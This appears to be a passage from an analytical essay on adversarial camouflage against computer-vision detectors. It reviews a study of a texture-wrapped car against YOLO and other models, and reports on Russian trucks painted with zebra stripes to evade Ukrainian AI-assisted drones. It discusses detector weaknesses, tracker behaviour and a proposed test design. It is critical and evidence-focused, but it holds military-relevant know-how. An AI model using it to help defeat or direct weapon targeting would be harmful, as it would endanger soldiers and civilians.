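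To study lighting, Di and colleagues took 200 more photographs of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed it in 7.6% of them, Faster R-CNN in 0.5% and SSD in none. They argue that dim light hides the fine texture, so the detectors rely on the car's outline, wheels and windows. This is plausible, but they report no evening results for the plain car. Faster R-CNN and SSD also did better on the wrapped car in the evening than on the plain car by day, so the evening photographs must have been easier for some other reason as well.

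Distance also hides fine texture. Di and colleagues photographed the car from near and far but do not report the results separately. The best evidence on distance still comes from the clothing trials, in which the patterns became less effective as people moved away.

The last cause is the robustness of the detectors. YOLOv5 lost the most, YOLOv8 less and YOLO11 least, which Di and colleagues read as steady improvement. But YOLOv5 may have lost the most because it is the most similar of the three to YOLOv3, the model under attack. Di and colleagues also suggest that training on COCO's varied scenes teaches detectors to rely on shape more than on texture. That may be true, but the detectors in the simulation had the same training and missed most of the camouflaged cars.

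A small drone test with 26 overhead photographs gave more dramatic results. In the examples given, YOLOv5 labelled the wrapped car "snowboard", Faster R-CNN labelled it "bottle", and YOLOv9 and DETR labelled it "cell phone". Overhead photographs show mostly the roof, which the texture covers completely, and little of the wheels. Di and colleagues call this a fundamental weakness of detectors, but they report no error rate and no overhead results for the plain car. The missing comparison matters because COCO detectors can struggle with ordinary cars seen from above, as YOLOv3 did in Liang and colleagues' simulation.

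### Zebra stripes on Russian trucks

A much larger, uncontrolled test may be under way in Ukraine. In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting photographs of military trucks painted with bold black-and-white patterns. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) identifies two truck models, the Ural and the KAMAZ, and two designs, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and the other with swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covers most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres, which the wrap on the Peugeot left bare.

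The bloggers say the patterns are meant to confuse Ukrainian drones that use AI to find or follow targets, particularly the US-made Hornet. RFE/RL, a news organisation that covers the region, reports that Ukraine uses these drones against supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The operator reportedly selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack.

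The argument for painting the trucks depends on the pattern being unfamiliar to the detector, although commentators often compare the paint to the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", so that they no longer look like the detector's training images. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), published on the news page of his group, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, adds that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in those images.

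Military detectors might be especially vulnerable because developers want them to recognise only a narrow set of targets, according to Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. A detector that learned to find military buses should not generalise to school buses, he told RFE/RL. The stricter a detector is about colour and markings, the more likely it is to reject a truck with the wrong ones. However, De Cubber's claim that the paint would affect the detector is conditional on the pattern being missing from its training data, and outsiders do not know what Ukraine's training data contain.

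The TNO tests on camouflaged vehicles are consistent with this argument but also suggest a limit to it. Painted stripes don't hide a truck's silhouette, wheels or size, and the camouflage that left most of these features visible reduced detector performance the least.

A military detector probably has no "zebra" class, so it cannot label a truck a zebra, as a COCO detector might. It could miss the truck or confuse it with another vehicle, but misclassifying a Ural as a KAMAZ would not protect the truck, because both are targets.

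Russia has tried to confuse image recognition before. In 2023, photographs showed its bombers with car tyres laid across the wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres make it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise a plane, but she gave no error rates. Tyres also cover part of the aircraft, so they are more like netting than paint.

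### Retraining, heat and human operators

The most common reply is that Ukraine can retrain its detectors. Humphreys expects any one design to work for only a short time, but he thinks retraining would take thousands of images of painted trucks, and Russia could then change the pattern. Retraining may need far fewer real photographs, since the TNO researchers recovered part of the detection performance lost to camouflage using only computer-edited pictures.

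RFE/RL suggests the swirling design may be a sign that the patterns are already changing. But Newdick described both designs on 1 June, within days of the first photographs, so they may equally have appeared at the same time.

Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, warns that retraining a detector too heavily on one pattern could make it flag similar things, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. Her comments come from a France 24 report, also available as Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). On roads that soldiers share with civilians, such false positives could lead to deaths.

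Thermal cameras pose a more basic problem for the paint. They record infrared radiation from engines, tyres and bodywork, so stripes that show in visible light may not appear in the thermal image at all. Marijan says the paint would offer very little protection if the drone relies mainly on a thermal camera. Newdick agrees, especially for longer infrared wavelengths. Nick Reynolds, of the British defence think tank RUSI, is more cautious, saying the result depends on how the drone combines its visible-light and thermal cameras and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

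Human operators are another obstacle. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strikes. A person watching the video can see at once that a striped truck is a truck. *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), an article on the Lithuanian news site Lrytas, reports that Defense Express, a Ukrainian military news site, expects the paint to have only a small psychological effect on operators, who might not even notice it on a thermal camera.

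This reply is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on when the human looks. If one operator supervises several drones and the software decides which objects to show, a truck that the detector misses may never appear on the operator's screen. Newdick assumes the paint is meant for this search phase. The Russian bloggers mostly talk about the last seconds of the flight, when jamming may have cut the link and the drone has to steer itself.

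In those last seconds, the drone may be able to follow a truck without recognising it. A simple tracker stores a small picture of the target, then looks for the area in the next frame that matches it best. Because it doesn't use class labels, an unfamiliar pattern doesn't hinder it, and strong contrast gives it more to match. A repeating pattern such as stripes could throw the match off by one stripe, because the shifted pattern looks much the same, but the drone would still be aimed at the truck.

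Russian military channels have raised this objection themselves. One, quoted in iDNES.cz's *Rusové nasadili na frontě „zebrovozy“. Věří, že kamufláž je ochrání před drony*, doubts that black and white stripes against soil and vegetation would confuse a tracker of this kind. Another jokes that the paint would help only if the trucks drove in a herd of zebras.

The stripes give up the concealment that green paint provides among trees and make the trucks stand out from a long way off. Newdick concludes that the paint makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the trucks, even through a camera. He adds that developers could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Striped trucks would then be easier for drones to detect than green ones.

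### No measured outcome

None of these reports gives a measured result, and everything the experts say about effectiveness is a prediction. The reports contain no miss rate for striped trucks, no recording of how a drone's detector responds to one, and no comparison of losses between painted and unpainted vehicles. The Brave1 spokesperson said that Ukraine was adapting to new camouflage but declined to discuss the details.

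Lrytas, drawing on a report in *The Telegraph*, says the monitoring group Tochnyi identified 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. This is the closest available measure of outcomes, but the count does not separate vehicles by paint, and most of the month had passed before the first photographs of striped trucks appeared.

Even a count that separated them would be hard to interpret. If striped trucks made up 4% of the traffic, about 5 of every 130 trucks hit would have stripes even if the paint had no effect, so a monthly count of 5 in 130 would not show that the paint works. Nobody outside the Russian army is likely to know the actual percentage. Units might also paint the trucks that drive the most dangerous roads, which would make the stripes look useless even if they helped.

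Photographs on social media are a biased sample, because people tend to post pictures of trucks that look strange and each side chooses which destroyed vehicles to show. Continued use of the paint would also be weak evidence that it works. As Marijan points out, the paint is quick and cheap, so an army might keep using it for a very small benefit, or in the hope of one.

A physical trial can answer the question that these reports leave open, because the researchers decide which truck gets the paint and can photograph the same truck with and without it. They also know the detector, its threshold and the distance. Four finishes would separate the likely causes of any misses:

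| Finish on the same truck | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Standard dark green | The normal miss rate |
| Plain grey, as bright on average as the stripes | The effect of losing the usual colour |
| Black and white in random blotches | The effect of strong contrast and false edges |
| Zebra stripes | Any further effect of the stripes themselves |

The test would need a detector trained on ordinary military trucks, since a COCO model has seen trucks in many colours and might hardly react. Retraining the detector with edited pictures of striped trucks and repeating the test would show how long the advantage might last. The researchers would need about 140 independent views of each finish to reliably distinguish a 15% miss rate from a 5% one. Views taken seconds apart from the same angle would not be independent. Photographing every finish on the same day would avoid the week-long gap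 that makes the Peugeot results hard to interpret.

The trial should use video as well as photographs, because a drone films a truck over many frames and has to detect it in only some of them. If a detector misses the truck in 17% of frames, as YOLOv5 did with the Peugeot, and the errors are independent, the chance of missing it in three frames in a row is 0.17³, or about 0.5%. The true figure would be higher, because the same paint appears in every frame and so the errors are not independent. A thermal camera beside the ordinary one would show whether the stripes are visible in infrared.
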